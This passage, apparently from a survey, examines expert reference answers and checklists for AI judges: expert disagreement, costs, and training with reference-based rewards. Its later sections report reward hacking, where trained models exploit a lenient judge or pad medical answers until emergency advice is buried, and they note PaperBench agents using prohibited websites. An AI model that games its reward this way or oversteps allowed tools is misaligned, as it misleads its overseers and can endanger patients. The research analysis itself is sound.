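It therefore seems better to correct an expert's good but flawed answer than to include it with a mark of 4. The study doesn't show whether a set of references covering the whole scale would cancel out each one's influence on the judges, because they saw only one reference at a time.

### One exam answer, three marks

Comparing the judge's accuracy with the reference's assumes that someone could establish which is right. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which qualified experts could not agree. Three examiners wrote a mock Thai bar examination, with three essay questions on civil and commercial law, and prepared the official answers in advance. All three examiners gave each of the same 15 essays a mark out of 10. Three AI judges (Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4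 Pro) also marked the essays, using the same official answers and marking regulation.

One essay concerned whether a company is bound by a director's dealings with outsiders who act in good faith. The candidate reached the right conclusions and discussed good faith, but never cited Section 1023/1, the decisive provision in the official answer. Examiner A gave the essay 1 mark, B gave it 7 and C gave it 8. The judges gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5.

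All six noticed the missing section but disagreed about how much it mattered, which the regulation doesn't specify. A correct conclusion earns at most 1 mark if the reasoning is "unusable", 5 or 6 if it is "acceptable", and 7 or 8 if it is "good". Examiner A put the essay in the "unusable" category, B and C put it in "good", and the judges put it roughly in the middle.

The study measures agreement with *Krippendorff's alpha*, which can be read like kappa but works for any number of graders. A negative value means the graders disagree systematically.

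| Essays | Three examiners | Three AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Questions 1 and 3 (10 essays) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Question 2 (5 essays) | −0.34 | 0.68 |
| All 15 | 0.36 | 0.77 |

The difference between the examiners and the judges comes entirely from question 2, and mainly from three essays that omitted Section 1023/1. Without those essays, alpha was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the judges. The sample is tiny, and the 95% interval for the examiners' overall alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71, so the result is better evidence of where experts disagree than of how much they disagree.

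The judges also agreed less without the official answer, with their alpha falling from 0.77 to 0.47. But on the disputed essay, the official answer led them to marks that no examiner had given. Those marks were close to the examiners' average of 5.3, so a developer who compared the judges with that average would have thought them excellent.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues then tried 23 more models. In total, 22 of the 26 judges gave the three disputed essays an average of at least 5, close to the scores from B and C. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came near A's scores, with an average of 2.3, and it gave one of the three essays 5.5. The researchers conclude that AI judges reproduce the majority's reading and miss the minority's. This may be right, but the minority is one examiner's view of three essays on one question. The threshold of 5 also favors the majority, since it counts judges that rated the reasoning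 as merely acceptable as agreeing with B and C.

Choosing a judge by its agreement with a panel would strengthen any such tendency. A judge that read the regulation as A does would agree less with the panel's average, so the developer would discard it.

### What one expert's reference captures

For this question, a checklist written by examiner A alone might have made Section 1023/1 a critical criterion, while one written by B might have given it one mark out of ten. A judge could apply either checklist perfectly and still contradict a qualified examiner. A fidelity test against the expert who wrote the checklist would not reveal this.

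A reference answer has the same limitation, though it is less obvious. It doesn't show which omissions its author would not penalize. In the Thai exam, the official answer showed what was missing but not how many marks to deduct for it.

Some disagreements between experts come from oversights and have a right answer, as most do in the proof corpus of Dekoninck and colleagues. One way to identify these disagreements is to show each expert the other's reasons. If one expert then changes their mark, the original mark was probably a mistake, and the developer can correct the reference. If neither does, the reference has to take account of both views.

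### Panels, shared criteria and schools of thought

Having a panel write the reference does not guarantee agreement. The Thai examiners prepared the official answers themselves before the exam and still disagreed. A panel has to agree on the ideal answer and on how many marks to deduct for each omission. It can best decide the deductions after marking a few real answers, because few people would think in advance of a candidate who applies the right rule without naming it.

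Developers can also use a panel's verdicts to choose a judge. *MA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of operational planning, had four planners mark 190 checklist items. It accepts a judge only if the judge's kappa with the planners' majority verdict is at least as high as the planners' average kappa with one another. The chosen judge reached 0.54, while the planners averaged 0.43. This minimum is sensible but easy to meet, because a majority verdict is easier to match than one person's. A majority verdict also leaves out any well-founded minority view.

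Another option is to keep only the criteria on which experts agree. The 34 consensus criteria in HealthBench test this approach. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by physicians on these criteria and found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Physicians can agree that an answer should "communicate clearly" and still disagree about whether a particular answer does.

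The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so disagreement did not come mainly from some physicians being stricter than others. The criterion explained 4% to 7% of the variation in disagreement, so most disagreement depends on the particular case. When a question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, the odds of a split were about two and a half times as high as for questions with no uncertainty. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Adding missing details, such as the patient's age or other medicines, might therefore make the criteria easier to apply, but missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

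Removing disputed criteria also has a drawback, because they may be the most important ones. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies to invented mental health messages. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities they rated, below the common minimum of 0.4. The psychiatrists disagreed most on suicide and self-harm and least on attention deficit disorder. A checklist limited to points of agreement would therefore have the least coverage of suicide and self-harm, where a bad reply could do the most harm.

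In interviews, the three psychiatrists explained their ratings by different approaches. One put safety first, another tried to keep the person engaged in the conversation, and the third gave weight to the person's culture. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such ratings produces an arithmetic compromise that represents none of these approaches. With only one psychiatrist per approach, the study can't show whether the differences come from schools of thought or personal habits, but the ratings differed in consistent directions, which random error wouldn't produce.

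When experts belong to different schools of thought, a developer can write a reference for each school and report the scores separately. A reply to someone in distress might score 9 out of 10 against the reference from a school that puts safety first and 4 against the reference from a school that values engagement. The average, 6.5, would hide this disagreement, because a reply that both schools find mediocre could get the same score. With separate scores, the people responsible for the product can choose between the schools. Someone must still decide which schools are legitimate, because with enough references almost any answer would satisfy one of them.

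Tests of judges would have to change in the same way. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) shows that the usual practice of reducing several experts' ratings to one "gold" label can be a poor way to validate a judge when more than one rating is right. Akarajaradwong and colleagues propose comparing each judge with every legitimate reading and reporting which ones the judge misses. Experts could also state the range of marks they would accept, so that a judge loses credit only for marks outside it.

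According to *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading open legal answers, no automatic grader in law has been tested on answers that reach a sound result through alternative reasoning. The review proposes routinely testing graders on such answers and leaving the final decision to the examiner.

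## What references cost and how to make them cheaper

Writing a reference for each school of thought takes more expert time than writing one answer, and even one answer isn't cheap. Most papers that introduce expert-written sets report only the total cost of the whole job, so readers have to estimate the cost of the reference alone.

### Hours, people and pay

Nine analysts at a financial services company drafted the finance questions and answers for Krumdick and colleagues, and the team kept the questions that were difficult, unambiguous and self-contained. Some of the analysts then checked every answer, and any correction they proposed went through the same check. Creating, cleaning and verifying each question and its answer took about an hour. The paper gives no separate times for these steps. It also gives no price, because the analysts did the work as part of their salaried jobs.

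The 38 professionals who wrote ProfBench spent 10 to 20 hours on each task, according to Wang and colleagues. That time included grading three models' answers, with about 92 yes-or-no verdicts per task and a short justification for each. They often earned more per hour than full-time jobs in their fields pay, but the paper doesn't state a rate.

The 101 tasks in ResearchRubrics took more than 2,800 hours to create. For each task, Sharma and colleagues had one person write the prompt and checklist, a second review them and work through changes with the writer, and a third do a final independent review.

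Starace and colleagues report that each paper's checklist and notes for PaperBench took "many tens of hours", spread over several weeks. Two engineers drafted the checklist, colleagues reviewed it, and one of the paper's authors checked it. The team contacted 42 authors to find 20 who would take part.

The table converts these times into money at $100 an hour, a hypothetical rate that Starace and colleagues use for an expert.

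| Set | What the reported time covers | Hours per question or task | Total hours | Total at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance questions | question, answer and checking | about 1 | about 160 | $16,000 |
| ProfBench | task, checklist and grading of three answers | 10–20 | 800–1,600 | $80,000–160,000 |
| ResearchRubrics | prompt, checklist and two reviews | about 28 | over 2,800 | over $280,000 |
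| PaperBench | checklist and notes on the paper | "many tens" | – | – |

None of these figures separates the effort spent on the question, the reference and the checking. PaperBench comes closest, because the research papers already existed and nearly all the time went into the checklists.

Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) call the cost of expert writing prohibitive in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of checklist methods. That depends on who is paying, since a large AI company could afford $280,000 though a university group might not be able to.

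According to the survey, 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, or about 185 each. *ClinConsensus* notes that models generated most of the conversations, so the physicians didn't have to write most of the questions. The hours of work are hard to estimate from the number of criteria, because the time per criterion varies. ProfBench took 20 to 39 minutes per criterion, including the grading, and ResearchRubrics took about 65 minutes. At those rates, HealthBench would have taken 16,000 to 52,000 hours.

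### When a reference pays for itself

A developer pays for a reference once and can reuse it for every candidate answer. Expert grading costs the same again for each new answer. Suppose a reference takes *h* minutes to write, and without it *k* experts would each spend *g* minutes grading an answer. Grading *n* answers directly takes *n* × *g* × *k* minutes, so the two methods take the same expert time when

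n = h / (g × k)

If *h* is 60 minutes, as in the finance study, and *g* is an assumed 5 minutes, the break-even point is 12 answers per question with one grader and 4 with three. Krumdick and colleagues collected six answers to each question and had three people grade each one. At 5 minutes per verdict, the 2,880 verdicts on the finance answers would have taken 240 hours, compared with about 160 hours for the questions and references.

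Public benchmarks easily pass these break-even points. Wang and colleagues tested more than 40 models. Other researchers can also reuse a published set for purposes its makers didn't plan. For example, *Does the Citation Matter?* applied HealthBench's criteria to Google's medical summaries without asking physicians to write new ones.

A company that wants to check its chatbot's answers to customers would do better to have experts grade a random sample of them than write references. Almost every question is new and has only one answer to grade, so *n* is 1. Paying an expert for 5 minutes to grade that answer costs far less than paying for an hour to write a reference.

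An *h* of 60 minutes is probably too high, because it includes the time spent writing the question, which both methods require. If writing the question takes half of that hour, the break-even falls to 6 answers with one grader and 2 answers with three graders. Careful human graders often use a reference too, as they did in the study by Krumdick and colleagues, who gave them the expert's answer. When they do, a judge saves expert time from the first answer.

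The formula also leaves out the cost of running the judge, which is usually small. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of professional research reports, Gemini 2.5 Pro graded 2,304 reports for $629, or about 27 cents each. Wang and colleagues paid $41.46 to run the same model as a judge on half of ProfBench. A small open model graded the same half for $0.50 and scored only 1.5 points lower on their combined measure of accuracy and fairness.

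Judging large coding projects is more expensive. On PaperBench, o3-mini costs about $66 per replication attempt and o1 about $830. Starace and colleagues estimate that an expert would need 12 hours, or $1,200, though elsewhere they say that grading by hand takes tens of hours. If *H* is the cost of the checklist, *G* the cost of expert grading and *J* the cost of the judge, the break-even becomes

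n = H / (G − J)

Suppose a checklist takes 50 hours to write, or $5,000. With o3-mini as the judge, each attempt saves $1,134, so the checklist pays for itself on the fifth attempt. With o1, which saves $370 per attempt, that happens on the 14th. The team made 646 attempts on the 20 papers, about 32 per paper, so the checklists would have paid for themselves with either judge.

### Costs the formula leaves out

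Someone also has to check the judge against experts. In the finance study, this took an estimated 240 hours of grading, or 90 minutes per question. Adding that to the hour for each reference raises the break-even point with three graders from 4 answers to 10. But that study was designed to measure judges, and most developers need to grade only a sample. Three experts who each grade 100 answers would take 25 hours in total, or about 9 minutes for each of the 160 questions, which raises the break-even point only to 4.6 answers.

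Testing a judge on checklists takes many more human verdicts. For *DRBench Pro*, people marked 3,695 criteria on just 12 reports, and a third annotator settled disagreements. At one minute per criterion, two people would have spent a combined 123 hours before the third began. HealthBench tested its judge against 60,896 grades from physicians, more than the number of criteria in the whole benchmark. Developers can reuse these verdicts to test a new judge, but the verdicts cover answers from older models, and newer models may make different mistakes.

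References also need maintenance. *LifeSearch* (2026), a set of everyday and professional research tasks, checks tasks with unusually low scores for flaws and tightens those that prove too easy. About 40% of its criteria name a specific number, event or document. This makes them easy to verify, but some will go out of date, just as the lease answer would if the accounting standard changed. Screening by score will catch a checklist that wrongly penalises every model, but it may miss one with a single bad criterion, because the score can still look ordinary.

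Questions can also leak into training data. Wang and colleagues keep half of ProfBench private for this reason, so outsiders get only half the benefit of the experts' work. Starace and colleagues warn that future models may have memorised the original code for the papers in PaperBench. In 10 of their 646 runs, agents used prohibited websites, and the team scored those runs zero.

Writing a reference may save no expert time if the question soon goes out of use. A reference that takes an hour to write and is used to grade 40 answers requires 1.5 minutes of expert time per answer. If the question leaks or becomes too easy after ten answers, that rises to 6 minutes per answer, which is longer than a single expert would have spent grading each one directly.

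### Editing a model's draft

An expert can often check an answer faster than they can write one. If a model drafts the reference and the expert needs 20 minutes to check and correct it, the break-even point with one grader falls from 12 answers to 4. Krumdick and colleagues found that references made from checked model answers worked nearly as well as expert-written ones, at least on questions the model could answer.

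An expert who checks references written by a model may miss some errors. In MT-Bench, 15 of GPT-4's 40 references for the maths and reasoning questions were faulty. An expert who caught 80% of these faults would still leave 3 of the 40 references wrong.

Having models write the first draft seems to help less with long checklists. In early experiments, Starace and colleagues found that models such as o1 were excellent at understanding and summarising papers but couldn't write a reliable checklist from start to finish. The drafts were also hard to review, because a PaperBench checklist has more than 400 requirements on average, and a reviewer has to notice if one is missing when hundreds of others look reasonable. The researchers still think people and models could write checklists together, and suggest having models criticise human drafts.

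Sharma and colleagues avoided drafts because of *anchoring*, the tendency to accept what a draft already says. Wang and colleagues also banned language models from every stage of annotation. Neither decision shows how large the effect of anchoring is.

The proof corpus of Dekoninck and colleagues provides some indirect evidence. Its graders saw o4-mini's lists of possible flaws but did not agree with that model significantly more often. However, a list of possible flaws prompts graders to check it, whereas a finished reference looks complete. It is also harder to notice what a draft leaves out than to reject a flaw that isn't there.

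The survey by Chen and colleagues describes a 2025 method in which experts refine a model's draft checklist once and judges then apply it to many answers. Sharing the checklist made human graders agree more. This is weak evidence that the model's draft didn't anchor the experts, because graders who share a checklist tend to agree more even if it is a poor one.

A better experiment would give half the experts drafts containing a few deliberate errors and have the other half answer the same questions from scratch. The share of errors that survived would measure anchoring, and comparing the two groups' hours would show how much time the drafts save. The survey also cites a 2026 study in which clinicians wrote checklists and model graders applied them, with agreement at the clinicians' level "at a fraction of the cost". That saving comes from automating the grading, so it doesn't show how much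 time an expert would save by starting from a draft.

### Using a stronger model's answers unchecked

Shi and colleagues paid about $40 for 60,000 references from DeepSeek-V3. Even at 5 minutes each, people would have needed 5,000 hours to write them, which would cost $500,000 at $100 an hour.

These references were for everyday requests. On specialist questions, nobody would notice the stronger model's mistakes, and answers would be graded against them. The method also helps little when a developer's judge is already one of the best models, because no stronger model exists to write the references.

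### Using what experts have already written

A model can extract criteria from textbooks, survey articles, court judgments and official mark schemes that experts have already written, so that an expert only has to check the criteria. Chen and colleagues describe one project that turned the structure of court judgments into checklists, which gave the criteria some legal authority.

DeepResearch Bench II is a set of research tasks based on investigative articles by experts. According to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), a model extracted the criteria, people revised them, and experts spent more than 400 hours reviewing the final 9,430 criteria. That is about 2.5 minutes of expert review per criterion, compared with 65 minutes of total work per criterion in ResearchRubrics.

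The true saving is smaller than this comparison suggests. The 400 hours exclude the time spent writing the articles and may exclude the manual revision. Confirming that a fact appears in an article is also quicker than deciding what a good answer to a new question should contain. Even if the true figure in that comparison were five times as high, it would be about a fifth of the figure for ResearchRubrics.

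ResearchQA shows how far extraction can scale. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that it has 21,400 questions from 75 fields, with about 7.5 criteria each, or some 160,000 criteria in total. Some of these criteria come from survey articles, but others come from a model's own knowledge, so the set is less firmly based on expert writing than its source material suggests.

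Existing texts have other drawbacks:

- **They limit the questions.** Sharma and colleagues point out that a set built on high-quality existing references mostly has to keep to academic and professional tasks. Few experts have published answers to ordinary consumer questions.
- **Their authors wrote them for another purpose.** The fire officers' replies in the study by Chae and colleagues were free to reuse, but many were too short to serve as a standard.
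- **They are often public.** A model may have seen the text in training, and a research agent with web access may find it during the test.

The expert who reviews an extracted checklist should check whether each criterion is necessary as well as true. *LifeSearch* has a useful rule that a criterion tied to a specific example stays optional unless the prompt requires that example.

Marked answers are another source of checklists. Chen and colleagues describe a method that revises a checklist wherever its scores differ from human marks. Even from a minimal starting checklist, the method produced one that matched checklists written by hand. It suits a school or company with an archive of marked answers, but the checklist will also reproduce the markers' habits, including their mistakes.

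### Saving experts for the questions models get wrong

A judge gains most from an expert's answer on questions it can't answer itself, so experts should spend most of their time on those. GPT-4o answered 68.1% of the 160 finance questions correctly, which leaves 51 wrong. If an expert takes 15 minutes to check each answer and another hour to replace each wrong one, the checking takes 40 hours and the replacements take 51. That makes 91 hours, compared with 160 if the expert wrote every answer at an hour each. A stronger model would leave fewer answers to replace.

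The expert still has to look at all 160 answers, because nobody knows in advance which are wrong. To save more time, a developer could have several models answer each question and send the expert only the questions on which the models disagree. This method misses questions on which the models all make the same mistake, and earlier sections showed that models share many of their errors. The expert should therefore also check a random sample of the answers on which the models agree. If 3 answers in a sample of 30 are wrong, about a tenth of the unchecked references probably are too, and the developer can decide whether that is acceptable.

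This method works less well on open questions. Several models would probably recommend different restaurants for the vegan friend, so disagreement doesn't show that any of them is wrong. For these questions, it is a better use of the expert's time to state what may vary between good answers.

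## Training models on reference-guided verdicts

Training a model takes far more grading than testing one. In one experiment by Shi and colleagues, a judge made 600,000 comparisons to train a single small model, so each reference gets heavy use. A judge's mistakes also matter more in training, because each one changes how the model writes its next answers instead of changing a single test score.

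### From a score to a change in the model

In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes several answers to a question and the judge gives each one a score, the *reward*. Training then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely and the others less likely, and the cycle repeats with new questions. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) describes the simplest way to include a reference, which is to pair every question with an expert's answer and have the judge score each of the model's answers against it.

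Most of the studies below use a method known as GRPO, which compares each answer with the others in its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and A_i is the answer's *advantage*, which sets how strongly training raises or lowers its probability. Suppose a model's four answers to the lease question score 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2 on a checklist. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.21, so the advantages are 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4.

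If the judge had scored every answer 0.2 higher, the advantages would be the same, so a judge that is equally generous to all answers does no harm in training. But if the judge marks down good answers for differing from the reference, it does a lot of harm, because the model learns to stop writing them.

The rewards also have to vary within a group. If all the answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often this happens with a pass-or-fail reward. If a model succeeds on a question 10% of the time and writes eight answers, all eight fail in 43% of groups. A checklist gives partial credit, so ties are less common.

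*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) learns from pairs of answers. For each question x, the judge picks a better answer y_w and a worse one y_l, and training lowers this quantity:

−log σ(β log[p(y_w|x) / p₀(y_w|x)] − β log[p(y_l|x) / p₀(y_l|x)])

In this formula, p is the probability under the model being trained and p₀ is the probability under the model before training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model must stay to its starting point. The formula's value falls as the model more strongly favours the better answer over the worse one. A developer can collect all the verdicts before DPO begins, but must run the judge throughout reinforcement learning.

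### Checklists made from reference answers

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on checklists for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. Experts or stronger models had written reference answers to these questions. GPT-4o (for medicine) and o3-mini (for science) turned each reference answer into a checklist, averaging 7.5 criteria. Qwen2.5-7B wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them.

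The researchers tried two rewards. The first was a weighted sum, for which the judge marked each criterion separately. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, avoiding a pitfall 0.9, important criteria 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. The second was an overall score, for which the judge read the whole checklist and gave the answer one mark from 1 to 10.

The overall score worked slightly better. Compared with training on a judge's marks without any reference, training on it raised HealthBench scores by up to 31% in relative terms and scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, by up to 7%. Its advantage over a judge that saw only the reference answer was small. One generic checklist for all questions did worse than checklists written for each question.

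In a second experiment, the researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench questions, for which physicians had also written checklists, and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on experts' answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's mark, no reference | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark, with the reference answer | 31.7% |
| Checklist by o3-mini, without the reference answer | 32.0% |
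| Checklist by o3-mini, from the reference answer | 35.9% |
| Checklist by physicians | 34.8% |

Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest checklist method significantly surpasses a judge given only the reference answer. The difference is 0.3 points, which is far too small to support that claim. A set-up that appears to be the same scores 35.9% in this comparison and 37.2% elsewhere in the paper, so even a one-point gap may be noise.

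The reference answer made a clearer difference, adding 7.8 points when the judge simply gave a mark and 3.9 points when o3-mini used it to write the checklist. A stronger checklist writer could provide some of this benefit without a reference answer. In a similar test without references, GPT-4o's checklists led to a score of 34.2%, compared with 32.4% for o3-mini's. The physicians' checklists did no better than those a model had made from a reference answer, which helps anyone who cannot pay for thousands of hours of expert writing.

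GPT-4o-mini gave the rewards and also graded the final HealthBench answers, so some of the improvement may be skill at getting high scores from that particular model. The GPQA-Diamond result doesn't have this problem, because a multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong.

Two examples from the paper show what can happen when a model turns an answer into a checklist. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. In the reference answer, the expert calculates a full correction of 780 mEq, then calls a cautious first dose of about 150 mEq "prudent". The checklist makes recommending about 150 mEq an essential criterion, so an answer with a different cautious dose would fail it, even if that dose were also reasonable.

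The other question is about boric acid, and its reference answer is one sentence saying that the acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. Only one of the checklist's seven criteria comes from that sentence. The model took the other six from the question or its own knowledge, so this checklist contains very little expert guidance.

### A reward from about 100 expert gradings

Bansal and colleagues, who work at the investment company Vanguard, started from a small amount of real expert judgment. Their model rewrites a user's question into a better search query. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers condensed the explanations into four weighted criteria:

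- keeping the meaning of the question (0.35)
- keeping names and other key details (0.25)
- being specific (0.25)
- being well formed (0.15)

Before training, they checked that a judge using these criteria ranked rewrites much as the experts had. The final reward combined the judge's score with a measure of how well the search worked.

| Reward used in training | Answer found in the top three results | Groups with varied rewards |
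|---|---|---|
| None (original question) | 71.9% | – |
| Pass or fail | 68.0% | 6.5% |
| Graded search results | 71.9% | 41.4% |
| Graded search results and expert criteria | 73.6–74.0% | 43.9–44.6% |

Training with the expert criteria improved searches by about two points over using the original question. The paper highlights a gain of up to 6% over pass-or-fail training, but pass-or-fail training made searches worse than leaving the question alone. The test used general-knowledge questions, although the paper is framed around finance. Rewards based only on graded search results gave a usable signal for about six times as many groups of answers as pass-or-fail rewards did, but the searches were no better than with the original question, so the expert criteria did contribute something. However, no run used criteria written by a model, and a model might well have come up with the same four.

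### Training on the model's own verdicts

Shi and colleagues used full reference answers and had each model judge its own answers. They took 60,000 everyday requests with references from DeepSeek-V3 and trained two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Qwen2.5-7B. They first fine-tuned each model to reproduce the references. Each fine-tuned model then wrote five answers per request and compared all ten pairs using the RefEval prompt. The best and worst answers to each request became a training pair for DPO.

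For comparison, the researchers chose pairs with other methods, including ROUGE, the word-overlap score, and ArmoRM, a *reward model* (a model trained on preference data to score answers). They tested the resulting models on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two sets of general requests.

| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
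| Fine-tuning on references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| … then DPO with ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| … then DPO, own verdicts without references | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| … then DPO, own verdicts with references | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| … then DPO with ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Including the references in the judge's prompt added between 2.3 and 5.6 points. That made the models' own verdicts about as useful as those of ArmoRM, which needed separate preference data. But most of Llama's improvement on AlpacaEval came from earlier steps, with fine-tuning on the references adding 28.9 points and training on the model's verdicts made without references adding another 13.6.

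Fine-tuning was the worst method in the experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, where experts wrote the answers, possibly because physicians write briefly while HealthBench's criteria reward thorough answers. DeepSeek-V3's answers, by contrast, are the kind that already does well on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

The benefit of using references in judging depended on the type of request. It was large for coding and mathematics with both models. For creative tasks, it was considerable with Llama but smaller with Qwen. Shi and colleagues suggest that a model needs more training before it can use a reference well on open-ended tasks. A reference story is also only one of many good stories, so it may contain less useful information for the judge.

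The quality of the references also mattered, but more on AlpacaEval than on Arena-Hard. With references from the weaker GPT-4o-mini, Llama scored only 44.4 on AlpacaEval, while its Arena-Hard score of 58.3 was almost the same as before.

No person wrote the references or graded the results. On both benchmarks, a GPT-4 model compares each answer with one from GPT-4. If the grader is biased toward DeepSeek-V3's style, a model that has learned that style will score well whether or not its answers are more useful. Judging against references could strengthen the effect, because RefEval instructs the judge to consider how closely an answer matches the reference. The bias is minor for one answer, but over 60,000 requests it could teach a model to write everything in the same style.

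### Rewards that need no judge

A program can also compare an answer with a reference directly. *BLEUBERI* (2025) trained models to follow general instructions, with BLEU, another word-overlap score, as the reward. The references came from strong language models. The trained models performed on par with models trained using reward models, and human evaluators found their answers equally helpful.

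This is a surprisingly good result for such a crude measure, and it's hard to reconcile with the ROUGE figures above. After fine-tuning Llama, Shi and colleagues gained only 2.5 points on AlpacaEval with ROUGE, compared with 20 with ArmoRM. Their models had already learned to reproduce the references, so rewarding similar wording may have added little. *BLEUBERI* also trained with GRPO, whereas Shi and colleagues used DPO.

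Another approach uses the model's own probabilities. In *RLPR* (2025), the model reasons about a question and answers it. The training program then replaces that answer with the reference and calculates the probability the model assigns to each word of the reference, given that reasoning. Good reasoning about the lease should make "$7,875" very likely and therefore receive a high reward.

The difficulty is combining the probabilities of many words. Suppose a reference has ten words, and the model gives nine of them a probability of 0.9 but the tenth only 0.01, because it would have used a synonym. The normalised product (the tenth root of all ten probabilities multiplied together) is 0.57, whereas it would have been 0.90 if the tenth word had also had a probability of 0.9. A plain average falls only to 0.81. *RLPR* reports that the normalised product is too sensitive to such small variations.

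*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) gives a mathematical reason for training on the probability that a model assigns to the reference answer. If a question has only one correct answer, and that answer can be written in only one way, this probability equals the average reward the model would get from checking its answers for an exact match. Using the probability directly gives the same training goal with less random noise.

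That argument doesn't apply to open questions. Good reasoning about the vegan dinner may lead to a different restaurant from the one in the reference, which makes the reference improbable and the reward low. Developers can at least instruct a judge to accept alternatives, which they can't do when the reward is a probability or a count of shared phrases.

### How training finds a judge's mistakes

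If 10% of a model's answers contain something the judge wrongly credits, a group of 16 answers has an 81% chance of including at least one, and training will make that kind of answer more common. The judge's error rate then rises even though the judge hasn't changed. This is usually called *reward hacking*, meaning that the reward goes up but the quality it stands for does not.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly it happens. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science checklists with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a much stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. The last column shows how often all three rejected the judge's verdict.

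| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the three models before training | New credits that all three rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Although the cheap judge reached 83% agreement, about two thirds of the model's apparent new successes by the end of training in medicine were wrong according to all three stronger models. On HealthBench, the model trained with this weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. *Rubrics as Rewards* also used GPT-4o-mini as its training judge.

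The two judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied. In the other 29%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. Experts could prevent many mistakes of the first kind by following PRBench's rule that each criterion must cover exactly one point.

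### When the checklist is the problem

A better judge doesn't help with faults that the checklist omits. When Mahmoud and colleagues used the strong judge, frontier models with the checklist preferred the trained model's answers, but frontier models without it preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a larger fall in medicine. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical checklists with the usual weighted sum, then tested it on HealthBench. Its score on the criteria for individual conversations rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which cover matters such as whether an emergency referral is clear, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

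The trained model wrote four times as much as before. It replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria, one of which is that the referral should not be buried in text. In another case, the advice to call 911 appeared only after more than 2,000 characters.

The researchers blame the addition of points. An answer that misses the most important decision can make up for it with easy advice, such as a reminder to drink enough water. They tested this without any training, by editing the original model's answers to 300 medical cases and recording how the reward changed:

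| Edit to the answer | Change in reward, in points |
|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | about +1 |
| Recommend an unnecessary, risky test | +0.3 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 |

Deleting the most important advice hardly changed the reward, while mentioning one more item raised it a lot. A developer could run this test on any checklist before paying for training.

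Cutting the answers by 42% did not change the consensus score, so length alone does not explain the fall. A judge from another model family ranked the models in the same order. Fine-tuning on answers from the same dataset did not cause a fall, which suggests that the problem is the reward, not the questions.

A model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied the physicians' criteria to these answers, and no clinician read them. Model judges agree only moderately with physicians on HealthBench's consensus criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues also relied on models. The best additional evidence comes from two judges without a checklist, which preferred the untrained model's medical answers, one in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%. On writing tasks, the same two judges preferred the trained model almost every time. Training on checklists therefore doesn't always make open-ended answers worse, at least as judged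 by other models.

### Remedies

The simplest precaution is to stop training in time, but the training judge's score can't be used to decide when, because it keeps rising. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger judge from a different model family grade the answers every 20 steps. If the training judge's score rises while the stronger judge's score falls, the model is probably exploiting the training judge, since a constant bias in either judge couldn't make the scores move in opposite directions.

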